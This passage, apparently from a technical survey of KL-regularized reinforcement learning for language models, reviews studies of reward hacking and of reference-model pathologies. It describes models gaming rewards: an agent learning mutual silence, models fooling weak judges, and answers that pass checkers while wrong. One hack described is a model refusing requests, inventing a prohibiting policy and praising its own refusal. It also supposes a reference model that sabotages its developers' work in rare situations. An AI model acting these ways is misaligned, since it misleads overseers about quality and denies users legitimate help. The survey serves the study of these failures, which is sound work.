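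The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and short exchanges leave room for more replies. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early to establish a pattern of mutual silence. After that, the reference model also predicted silence, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it couldn't establish the pattern completely, but it still used nearly all of its budget trying and had moderate success.

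The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred each policy, with 95% margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points:

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the reference | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against the reference | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

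A policy that is almost always silent can stay within 10 nats of the reference only if the reference gives that pattern a probability of at least about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would repeatedly give no answer to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations. They conclude that the agent is probably further from the process that produced the training data than from the model of that process. This is a plausible guess, but nobody measured the real frequency, and internet text is not the behaviour of a trusted teacher.

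When conversations were longer but the total KL budget stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. The average divergence per token can therefore be low even when the model switches early to a very different policy.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't directly confirm the theorem. The theorem's policy is simple because it maximizes reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. They also think the language model and the training process were both too weak to show the full failure. The theorem concerns an unrealistic learning algorithm, but they argue that if unusually careful, open-minded reasoning fails, developers should worry as their systems get closer to reasoning that way.

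### An imitator that asks for help

They propose changing the reference. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all its models of the person, so a harmful action gets some probability if even one model allows it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a pessimistic imitator that keeps a set of models that are still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person for help.

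Suppose one plausible model predicts that the person will go left 70% of the time and right 30%. Another predicts that the person will go left 50% of the time, go right 49.9%, and take a harmful action 0.1%. The pessimistic imitator goes left 50% of the time, goes right 30%, asks for help the remaining 20%, and never takes the harmful action.

If the set of plausible models includes the correct one, the pessimistic imitator can't give any action a higher probability than the person does. Since KL(π‖π_ref) rises when the reference probabilities fall, every policy is at least as far from the imitator as from the person. Any KL budget relative to the imitator therefore also holds relative to the person, and it rules out actions the person would never take. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

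The correct model stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ if the designer sets the plausibility threshold below δ times that model's prior weight. The designer doesn't know this weight, and it could be tiny if the prior favors short programs. A very low threshold keeps many wrong models in the set, so their predictions differ more and the imitator asks for help more often.

Requests for help become rarer over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, taken over all time steps, is finite. A probability that falls as t^−0.34 satisfies this condition but still leads to roughly 14,000 requests in the first million steps.

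The exact method is intractable, and nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. No leading language model uses anything like it. A natural approximation would be to train several models and use the lowest probability any of them assigns, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible, because all the models might miss the same possibility. The method also needs people available to answer, and an agent held close to human behaviour may not reach the highest levels of performance.

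### Good actions that the reference has lost

The penalty also makes it hard for an agent to recover good actions that the reference rarely or never takes. For the agent to choose such an action half the time, the action's value must exceed the alternative's by about τ ln(1/π_ref), where π_ref is the action's small probability under the reference. At τ = 0.1 and a reference probability of one in a million, the required gap is about 1.4. If the reference probability is zero, the agent never chooses the action, however large the gap.

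*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) studies this problem in small language models. Developers often produce such models by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Distillation tends to preserve common behaviour and lose rare behaviour. Using the distilled model as the reference then makes the lost behaviour hard to learn, because the agent seldom samples it and so rarely gets a reward for it. When the agent does get a reward, the KL penalty offsets part of it.

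The first test of this used two-dimensional points. The true distribution had eight clusters, a broad model could represent six of them, and a distilled model could represent three or four. The reward favoured one cluster. Over 20 random seeds and nearly all settings, training the broad model on the reward and then distilling it gave higher and more consistent rewards than distilling first. More training didn't fix the distilled model. Before training on the reward, the broad model's average reward was only slightly higher than the three-cluster model's, but it produced more than twice as many samples near the maximum.

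An experiment with SmolLM2 language models gave similar results. Cha and Cho trained a 360-million-parameter model on the reward before distilling it into a 135-million-parameter one, and compared this with distilling first. Over three seeds, training before distillation led to a higher reward with both PPO and DPO. But the comparison also changes the size of the trained model. The reward came from another model distilled from the same 360-million-parameter model, which may have favoured the larger model further. And since the agent rarely samples lost behaviour even without a penalty, the experiments don't show how much of the damage comes from the anchor.

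At moderate temperatures, the lack of samples may well be a larger obstacle than the penalty. Cha and Cho emphasize that the penalty becomes infinite as the reference probability goes to zero, but it grows only logarithmically. In the example it is 1.4, which is large but finite, whereas an agent that starts with a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the good action needs about a million samples to see it once.

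### False confidence in unfamiliar states

A reference can also exclude good actions because its distribution of actions is too narrow. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in simulated robots. The reference was a neural network fitted to expert demonstrations. For each state, it predicted a bell-shaped distribution of actions with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. In states far from the demonstrations, where its predictions should have been uncertain, σ₀ fell toward zero and kept falling as training continued.

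The KL penalty for an agent whose own mean is μ includes the term

(μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²)

If the reference's mean is off by 0.5 and its variance σ₀² is 1, shifting the policy's mean to correct the error adds 0.125 nats to the KL penalty. With a variance of 0.01 it adds 12.5 nats, and with a variance of 0.001 it adds 125. The gradient pulling the agent toward μ₀ also grows in proportion to 1/σ₀². If the reference's variance is smallest in the states where it is least reliable, the anchor is strongest in those states.

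Rudner and colleagues fixed the reference policy's mean at that of a policy that achieved 60% of optimal performance and varied only the variance, from 0.01 down to 0.001. As the variance fell, the KL penalty and the gradients exploded, and returns dropped or collapsed.

A second test used a simulated hand that had to open a door. All the reference policies had the same mean actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time on their own. When neural networks supplied the variance, the trained agents succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse. When the variance came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, the agent succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The usual repairs didn't fix the neural networks. They already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, and combining several of them into an ensemble still gave poorly calibrated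 uncertainty.

This is strong evidence about the cause, because only the variance differed. The remedy is also practical for a robot with a few thousand recorded actions. With 15,000 data points, one stage of training took 47 seconds instead of 12. Scaling a Gaussian process to the training data of a language model would be much harder.

The remedy also conflicts with the concern about unprecedented events. Rudner and colleagues want the reference to be uncertain in unfamiliar states so that the agent is free to find something better. Cohen and colleagues show that this uncertainty lets an agent pursue harmful reward. The right choice depends on whether the value estimates are reliable in those states. In a door-opening task with a clear test of success, an uncertain reference is preferable. When the reward could be wrong in new situations, neither a falsely confident reference nor a permissive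 one is a good choice, which is why the pessimistic imitator asks for help.

### Biases and unsafe aims that the reward doesn't correct

A KL penalty keeps the reference's odds between equally rewarded outputs, so the trained model inherits any bias between them. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is a problem even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference chooses A 90% of the time. At τ = 1, the regularized model's odds are the product of these two odds, so it chooses A 93% of the time. If the reference almost never gives B, the trained model will almost never give it either, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. Replacing KL divergence with another divergence of the same general type doesn't remove the bias.

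Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus at τ = 1, so that the model's answers match the spread of human preferences. The entropy bonus alone made a small model, OPT-1.3B, produce nonsense, so they kept the KL penalty for outputs that are very unlikely under the reference policy and used the entropy bonus for the rest. This combination reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% on Llama-2-7B and by 41% on OPT-1.3B. Matching preferences is a sensible goal when people want different things, but less so when a question has one right answer and 40% of people get it wrong.

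A bias can also grow if the reward favours it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses models that agree with a user's false belief. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by the average of exp(r/τ) among agreeing answers divided by the same average among correcting answers, so sycophancy increases exactly when this ratio is above 1. In the paper's experiments, reward models often scored agreement higher than correction, and this predicted the direction of the change in behaviour.

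Shapira and colleagues add that if the reference is nearly certain of the facts whatever the user believes, there is almost no sycophancy to amplify. This holds only while the ratio is moderate, unlike in the one-in-a-million example, where the reference is also nearly certain but the ratio is 485 million. They also derive the smallest change to the reward that prevents sycophancy from increasing. It is a penalty on agreement, which a developer can apply only after identifying the bias.

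Unsafe aims are harder to correct because they may not affect the reward. Suppose a reference model behaves well in every situation training covers but would sabotage its developers' work in some rare situation. If sabotage and honest work get the same reward, the regularized optimum sabotages as often as the reference does. If sabotage gets a higher reward, it becomes more common. Only a reward that penalizes sabotage can reduce it, and a strong KL penalty then slows the correction. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues require the people being imitated to be trustworthy at least about the particular outcomes the designers want to avoid.

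### When training would do better than the reference's mix

The same invariance applies to wrong answers that an automatic checker accepts. Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time, gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts 10% of the time, and otherwise gives answers that the checker rejects. The accepted answers all earn the same reward, so the penalty keeps the correct and wrong ones in a ratio of 4 to 1 at every temperature. As the temperature falls, the model approaches 80% correct answers and 20% accepted wrong ones, which doubles the original share of accepted wrong answers.

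In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) compared this prediction with actual training. They trained a network with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems, a setup small enough for them to compute the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer.

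When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, training without a KL penalty reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong from about 13% to 2.5%. Training penalized each wrong answer on the other 63 problems, and because all the problems shared the network's parameters, this also made the answer less likely on the problem where it passed. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems on which a wrong answer passed no longer mattered.

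Raising the KL penalty's coefficient to 0.3 cancelled this correction, returning the wrong share to its starting level and cutting accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. With that mix, accuracy could not have exceeded about 87% even if the model had given only accepted answers. About two thirds of the lost accuracy therefore came from preserving the mix, and the rest came from rejected answers that the penalty kept the model giving.

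The opposite can happen when all 64 problems accept the same wrong answer, because nothing then makes that answer less likely. At the learning rate the researchers would normally have selected, the results varied widely between runs. At a higher learning rate, the wrong answer's share rose by 60 percentage points on average, and a strong enough penalty would have held it near its original level. Li and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty helps only when the base model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix that training would reach without the penalty. The network is tiny and the researchers planted the wrong answers, so the experiment shows that both outcomes are possible but not which is more common in large models.

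### Departing from the reference only where there is evidence

A KL penalty penalizes a departure from the reference equally whether the evidence for it is strong or weak. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) propose SPIBB, a rule that depends on the evidence. The agent learns from a fixed set of data collected by an existing policy, the baseline. If an action appears in the data fewer than a set number of times in a given state, the agent copies the baseline's probability for it. The agent gives all the remaining probability to the best of the actions that appear often enough.

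In the example with τ = 0.05, KL regularization raised an action's probability from one in a million to 99.8%. The dataset would almost certainly contain too few examples of that action, so SPIBB would leave its probability at one in a million, however high its estimated value was.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy's return is at most slightly lower than the baseline's. This holds even if the baseline is bad, because the guarantee is only relative to it. But the bound is very loose. In a task with 25 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, the agent would need about 33 million examples of an action before it could change that action's probability, if the bound's error term is to stay below a tenth of the largest possible return with 95% confidence. The method did much better than the bound suggests in experiments on small tasks, which the researchers repeated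 100,000 times with new data. It outperformed earlier methods on average and in the worst 1% of runs.

Copying the baseline also preserves its bad actions wherever data are scarce. One variant lets the agent make a poorly tested action less likely than under the baseline, but never more likely. This variant loses the proven guarantee, but it was even safer in the experiments. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the sharp cutoff with a limit on how far the policy can move from the baseline, which tightens as uncertainty grows. This version is less conservative and still has a guarantee.

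These methods originally required the exact baseline policy. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, prove that an estimate from the same data is enough, though it adds a possible loss that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded trajectories. In the 25-state task, the bound on this added loss is about a quarter of the largest possible return with 10,000 trajectories and 2.5% with a million. Imitation errors are less dangerous here than under a KL penalty because the agent copies the estimated probability of a rare action without multiplying it by exp(Q/τ).

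The guarantee covers only the recorded reward. If the baseline often takes an action that earns reward and causes unrecorded damage, SPIBB has plenty of data on that action and may choose it every time. The rule also needs a useful way to count examples. Laroche and colleagues use approximate counts for tasks with too many states to list, but almost every long text a language model writes is new. A rule that counted only exact matches would copy the reference. A looser rule would need a measure of when two texts are similar enough for evidence about one to apply to the other.

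## Does a KL penalty limit reward hacking in language-model training?

Published results are mixed on whether a KL penalty limits reward hacking in language models. In one study, models hacked the reward about equally at every penalty strength. In another, the penalty only slowed a model's decline. In a third, accuracy was 56% with the penalty and 2% without it. The theorems alone can't answer the question, because they describe exact optima and real training works differently.

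### How developers apply the penalty

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of outputs, and a reward model, an automatic checker or a judge (another language model that grades outputs) scores each one. GRPO converts each reward r into an advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, and clips each update to keep the policy from changing too much at once. A separate KL penalty in the objective subtracts τ times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model at each sampled token.

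Training may end before the policy reaches the regularized optimum, and the model can't exploit an error in the reward until it happens to produce an output that triggers the error. Xu adds that noise from sampling and gradient updates constantly disturbs the policy and may cause much of the variation between training runs.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what τ means. In the reward's original units, the temperature becomes roughly τ times the group's standard deviation, so it is close to zero when all the outputs in a group score almost the same. If eight outputs tie exactly, every advantage is zero and the reward has no effect on the model. But if one output scores 0.0001 more than the others, its advantage is √7, or about 2.6, the same as if it had scored 1 more. The stability bounds assume a fixed temperature, so they don't cover this case. Developers usually add a small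 constant to the denominator, but this helps only when the score differences are about as small as that constant. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division.

### Proxy and gold-standard rewards

To detect reward hacking, researchers need a measure of quality that training doesn't use. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a large "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judgement. They labelled data with this model, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and then trained language models to maximize the proxy reward. The proxy reward kept rising during training, while the gold-standard reward rose and then fell.

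They found that the gain in gold-standard reward roughly followed a simple formula. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, then

gain = d · (a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants for a given proxy. The gain peaks at ln d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero at ln d = a/b. The KL divergence at which the model has lost its entire gain is therefore e², or about 7.4, times the divergence at the peak.

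They also varied the KL penalty. At a given divergence, a stronger penalty gave a higher proxy reward but no measurable improvement in the gold-standard reward. The penalty acted much like early stopping, because it stopped the model earlier on the same curve. That can still be useful, but a developer without a gold standard doesn't know which penalty would stop the model near the peak. They cautioned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

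### Similar hacking at every KL weight

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the same design with newer models. Their gold standard was OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which scored outputs from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict these scores, and then trained three chat models on the judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps. Some judges gave a score without reasoning first. Most chat models trained on these judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from them, while their gold-standard scores fell. With a larger judge, the gold-standard scores peaked higher and fell later, but the chat models still hacked the judge.

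For the KL test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the largest of these judges with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The model hacked the judge in a similar way at all five weights. The test used only one judge and one chat model, but the nonzero weights cover a hundredfold range.

The Boltzmann formula suggests why even the largest weight failed. Liu and colleagues divided rewards by the group's standard deviation, so if one kind of output scores two standard deviations above the rest, the optimum multiplies its odds by about exp(2/τ). At τ = 0.1, that is about 485 million. A trick that the original model used only once in 100 million outputs would appear in about 83% of the trained model's outputs. This is a rough estimate, because the standard deviation changes during training, but the result agrees with the theory. A much larger weight might have worked, though the model would have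 learned less.

Chat models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring kept improving on the gold-standard score, but Llama did so by learning to refuse the request, invent a policy that prohibited it, and add a note praising its own refusal. Rewriting the gold-standard judge's instructions to target this strategy didn't help. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a creative-writing benchmark, where Llama beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues ran the KL comparison only with a judge that didn't reason, so we don't know whether a KL penalty would have prevented this. The result also weakens the evidence from any experiment that relies on a gold-standard model, since a rising score may mean that the trained model has learned to exploit the gold standard too.

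Reward hacking also persists in a more recent training setup with a KL term. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on reward models fitted to people's preferences. In clinical counselling, the reward model's score kept rising while the score on an outside benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. In creative writing, the benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic".

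Every run used the same KL penalty, so the experiment can't show how much reward hacking the penalty prevented. If the penalty compared the model with a recent copy of itself, it did little to keep the model near its starting point.

### Better results with a judge that is easy to fool

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report results that are more favourable to KL penalties. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. In one version, the reward came from an automatic check of the answer and its format. In the other, a small language model replaced the check for correctness. This judge saw the right answer and gave a score from 1 to 5, but the model could still fool it. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved:

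| Training | 0.5B, checker | 1.5B, checker | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularization | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the automatic checker, the KL penalty didn't help the larger model and lowered the smaller one's accuracy by 8 percentage points. With the judge, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9% without regularization but was 55.5% with the penalty. The smaller model gained 3.5 points, which is weak evidence because its three runs without regularization varied by about that much. The researchers didn't repeat the larger model's runs, but a gap of more than 50 points is unlikely to be noise.

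They also trained models on general instructions, with a reward model fitted to preferences from GPT-4.1 nano, which also judged how often the outputs beat reference answers. A KL penalty raised this win rate from 12.8% to 16.9% for the smallest model, from 21.7% to 27.6% for the middle one, and from 44.2% to 52.8% for the largest. Every run used early stopping, so the penalty did more than end training sooner. This is hard to reconcile with the finding of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, although the penalty had some advantage because the researchers tuned its strength for each model size.

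Gradient regularization did better than the KL penalty in all seven comparisons. It replaces the anchor with a penalty on the squared length of the policy gradient:

J(π) − γ · ‖∇J(π)‖²

Here J is the expected proxy reward, γ sets the strength of the penalty, and the gradient measures how steeply J changes with the model's parameters. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacks often sit on narrow peaks, where a small change in the output greatly changes the proxy reward but hardly changes the real quality. Gradient regularization penalizes steep gradients, which steers training toward flatter regions where the reward is less sensitive to the policy's parameters. A KL penalty instead makes the policy less sensitive to the reward.

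Their proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that varies smoothly, so for language models the argument depends on the experiments. They also acknowledge that the reward can be wrong even in a flat region. For example, a judge might score flattery highly so consistently that there is no narrow peak to avoid.

### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

Some researchers have tried to avoid external graders by rewarding a model for being confident in its output. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, tested four such rewards on programming problems, mostly with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. All four led to early gains followed by collapse, as the model became more confident without becoming more accurate. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved at the best point and at the end of training, with and without a KL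 penalty:

| Reward | Best, τ = 0 | End, τ = 0 | Best, τ = 0.005 | End, τ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a uniform distribution | 15.2 | 9.3 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| Low entropy at each token | 16.6 | 13.9 | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| High probability of the chosen tokens | 15.1 | 13.9 | 15.3 | 14.2 |
| Gap between the two likeliest tokens | 15.0 | 13.3 | 15.9 | 14.1 |

The penalty led to a better final result for three of the four rewards, but the differences are small except in the first row. The first-row comparison is also biased toward the penalty, because the penalized run ended at step 80 and the unpenalized run at step 200.

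The penalty sometimes changed the form of the collapse. Under three of the rewards, models trained without it filled nearly all of the 8,192 available tokens with low-entropy text, while models trained with it shortened their answers from about 7,300 tokens near the start of training to between 1,000 and 1,200. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty slowed the loss of variety but didn't substantially improve final accuracy. Jin and colleagues conclude that it delays collapse but doesn't prevent it. But they tried only one nonzero weight, 0.005, which is low enough that even the exact optimum could be far from the reference.

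### When the anchor stops pulling

A KL penalty can also lose its effect during training. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a scoring rule meant to discourage made-up answers. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ, and declining to answer earns 0. The best strategy is to answer only when the chance of being right is above λ/(1+λ), which is 82% for λ = 4.5.

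Write the probability of answering a question as p = 1/(1 + exp(−v)), so that v is the log-odds of answering. Gradient training changes v in proportion to

p(1 − p) · [ m − τ(v − v₀) ]

where m is the expected score from answering and v₀ is the reference model's log-odds. The bracket is zero at v = v₀ + m/τ, which is the Boltzmann policy. But the factor p(1 − p) multiplies both the reward and the anchor's pull. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and only 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times. By then both forces are 2,500 times weaker, and the model barely moves.

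If each question had its own v, training would be slow but would move toward the right policy. In a language model, all questions share the same parameters, so when most training questions are too hard, the model learns to decline questions in general, including ones it could answer. The KL penalty for declining everything is also small. A model that does so is only 2.1 nats from a reference that answers 88% of the time, so at τ = 0.01 the penalty is about 0.02.

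Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. The model's first token was a choice between answering and declining. In all three runs, the median probability of answering 500 easy questions that weren't in the training data fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. The model still got 94% to 97% of them right when the researchers forced it to answer. In a control experiment, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty on them, and the model continued to answer the easy ones.

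After the collapse, the reward gradient was zero, compared with 108 in the control, and the anchor's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps, then began answering many of the easy questions again.

An entropy bonus has the same weakness, because its pull also vanishes as p approaches zero. Reversing the KL divergence to KL(π_ref‖π) avoids the problem. Its pull is proportional to p_ref − p, where p_ref is the reference model's probability of answering, so the pull stays large when the model has stopped answering. Che and colleagues instead recommend making the model always answer and state its confidence, and filtering out low-confidence answers after training.

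This failure isn't reward hacking, because the score was exactly what the designers wanted. The researchers also chose a mixture of questions that would meet the conditions for collapse. But the same failure could plausibly happen to a model that has fully adopted a reward hack, because its former good outputs would be so rare that the penalty would hardly pull it back toward them.

### Keeping, dropping or resetting the reference

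Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of the open-weight models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards to let training move the model further from its starting point. The developers of Kimi kept it because it makes training more stable. Liu and colleagues left it out by default when training both judges and chat models because it didn't improve performance. Jin and colleagues also set it to zero in their main experiments.

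Some developers periodically replace the reference with the current model, originally to stop the KL term from growing until it dominated the reward. As with a penalty toward the previous policy, if each of i rounds reaches its exact optimum, the result is the same as training once against the original reference with the KL weight reduced from τ to τ/i.

In real training the two methods were not equivalent. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a separate reward model as the gold standard. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary:

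| Model | Fixed reference | Periodic resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, none of the lower KL weights tried with a fixed reference matched the resets. The training reward rose quickly after each reset and then levelled off. If training continued past that point, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current outputs. How training proceeds therefore matters, even when the theory predicts the same final policy.

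Resets also weaken the protection that a trusted original model provides against rare harmful outputs. If the reward has range B, an output can become at most exp(B/τ) times more likely after one round, but this limit rises to exp(5B/τ) after five rounds with resets.

### What could explain the conflicting results

Whether a KL penalty helps probably depends most on the quality of the reward. In the mathematics experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, the same penalty was useless or harmful when an automatic checker provided the reward, but it helped the larger model a lot when the reward came from a judge that was easy to fool. Developers who drop the penalty for rule-based rewards therefore have a reason to, but it doesn't apply to learned reward models.

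KL weights are also hard to compare between studies. The same τ allows a much larger departure from the reference policy when rewards range from 0 to 9 than when they range from 0 to 1, and dividing by the group's standard deviation also changes the weight's effect. Liu and colleagues divided by the standard deviation, while Ackermann and colleagues did not and searched for the best weight in each setting. A negative result at τ = 0.01 in one study therefore doesn't contradict a positive result at the same weight in another.

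How effective a KL penalty looks can depend on how long training runs. If the penalty only delays hacking, it will look effective after 80 steps but may show no benefit after 1,200. The method of comparison can also change the result. Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared models at equal KL divergence, which removes any benefit from stopping earlier that a comparison of final checkpoints would include.

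The starting model may also matter, since it usually serves as the reference. Jin and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B solved 41.5% of the programming problems after training with one confidence reward, compared with 34.6% after training on real tests. The same reward made the 1.5-billion-parameter model worse. None of these studies varied only the quality of the reference. This is a serious gap because a reference can itself make a hack likely, as with the teacher that learned to say nothing.

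### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow task sometimes makes it behave badly in many other areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may also start giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. The experiments above measured answer quality on the training task or similar ones, so they don't show whether a KL penalty prevents emergent misalignment.

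In theory, the usual KL penalty protects behaviour on other prompts only indirectly, because training computes it only on the training prompts. If those prompts are all about code, changing the model's answers to medical questions does not increase the penalty. Staying close to the reference on code might also keep the shared parameters from changing much elsewhere, but no bound guarantees this. To protect other behaviour directly, a developer would have to compute the divergence on a broad set of unrelated prompts as well, which would still let the model learn the narrow task.

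Baldo and colleagues found a mild example of training changing text that the reward didn't cover. Their reward model scored only the final story, not the reasoning before it, yet the share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

### Testing continuity directly

Xu started with a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images, and trained it using separate reward models for safety, human values and general quality. Two runs used the same data and differed only in a slight modification to the safety reward model, yet the resulting models scored very differently on a range of safety and values benchmarks. A third run used the first run's reward models but left out about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data, which also changed the results considerably.

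Xu describes this as strong evidence that small reward changes can cause large policy changes. The results fit that theory but don't test continuity. Xu doesn't report how large the reward change was, so the policy change can't be compared with a bound. Xu also didn't repeat runs with identical rewards, which might have differed just as much. Because Xu didn't vary the temperature, the experiment can't show whether regularization would have made the change smaller.

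Baldo and colleagues ran a similar comparison for a different purpose. They retrained their counselling reward model with about 15,000 extra examples that discouraged the hacks they had found. Its accuracy on test data barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, but the next language model trained against it hacked it in mostly different ways. Reward models with similar test accuracy can therefore lead to different behaviour. This doesn't test continuity either, because similar accuracy doesn't mean that the two reward models scored every output similarly, and the new examples targeted the old hacks.

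A direct test would change the reward by a known amount. For example, a researcher could add 0.01 to the reward of every output that flatters the user and subtract 0.01 from every other output. At the regularized optimum, this multiplies the odds of flattery by exactly exp(0.02/τ). If 10% of outputs were flattering before the change, the theory predicts:

| Temperature τ | Flattering outputs after the change |
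|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.9% |
| 0.02 | 23.2% |
| 0.01 | 45.1% |

The researcher would train models at several temperatures, including zero, with reward changes of several sizes. They would repeat each setting with several random seeds, and the runs with an unchanged reward would show how much models differ by chance. They should not divide the rewards by the group's standard deviation, since that would change the temperature during training. They should also train until the policies stop changing. Otherwise, two models might differ little only because neither had time to move far.

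The researcher could also run a broader test on the same models by sampling outputs from each and comparing the probabilities that two models give them, to estimate the KL divergence between the models. With a reward error of 0.01 and τ = 0.1, in theory this divergence is at most 0.005 nats for a complete output of any length. If models trained on identical rewards differ by much more than that, randomness in training matters more than the instability that regularization removes. A small network like the one Li, Pandey and Chen used for multiplication problems would be a good place to start, because researchers can calculate the divergence exactly from the probabilities of every possible answer.
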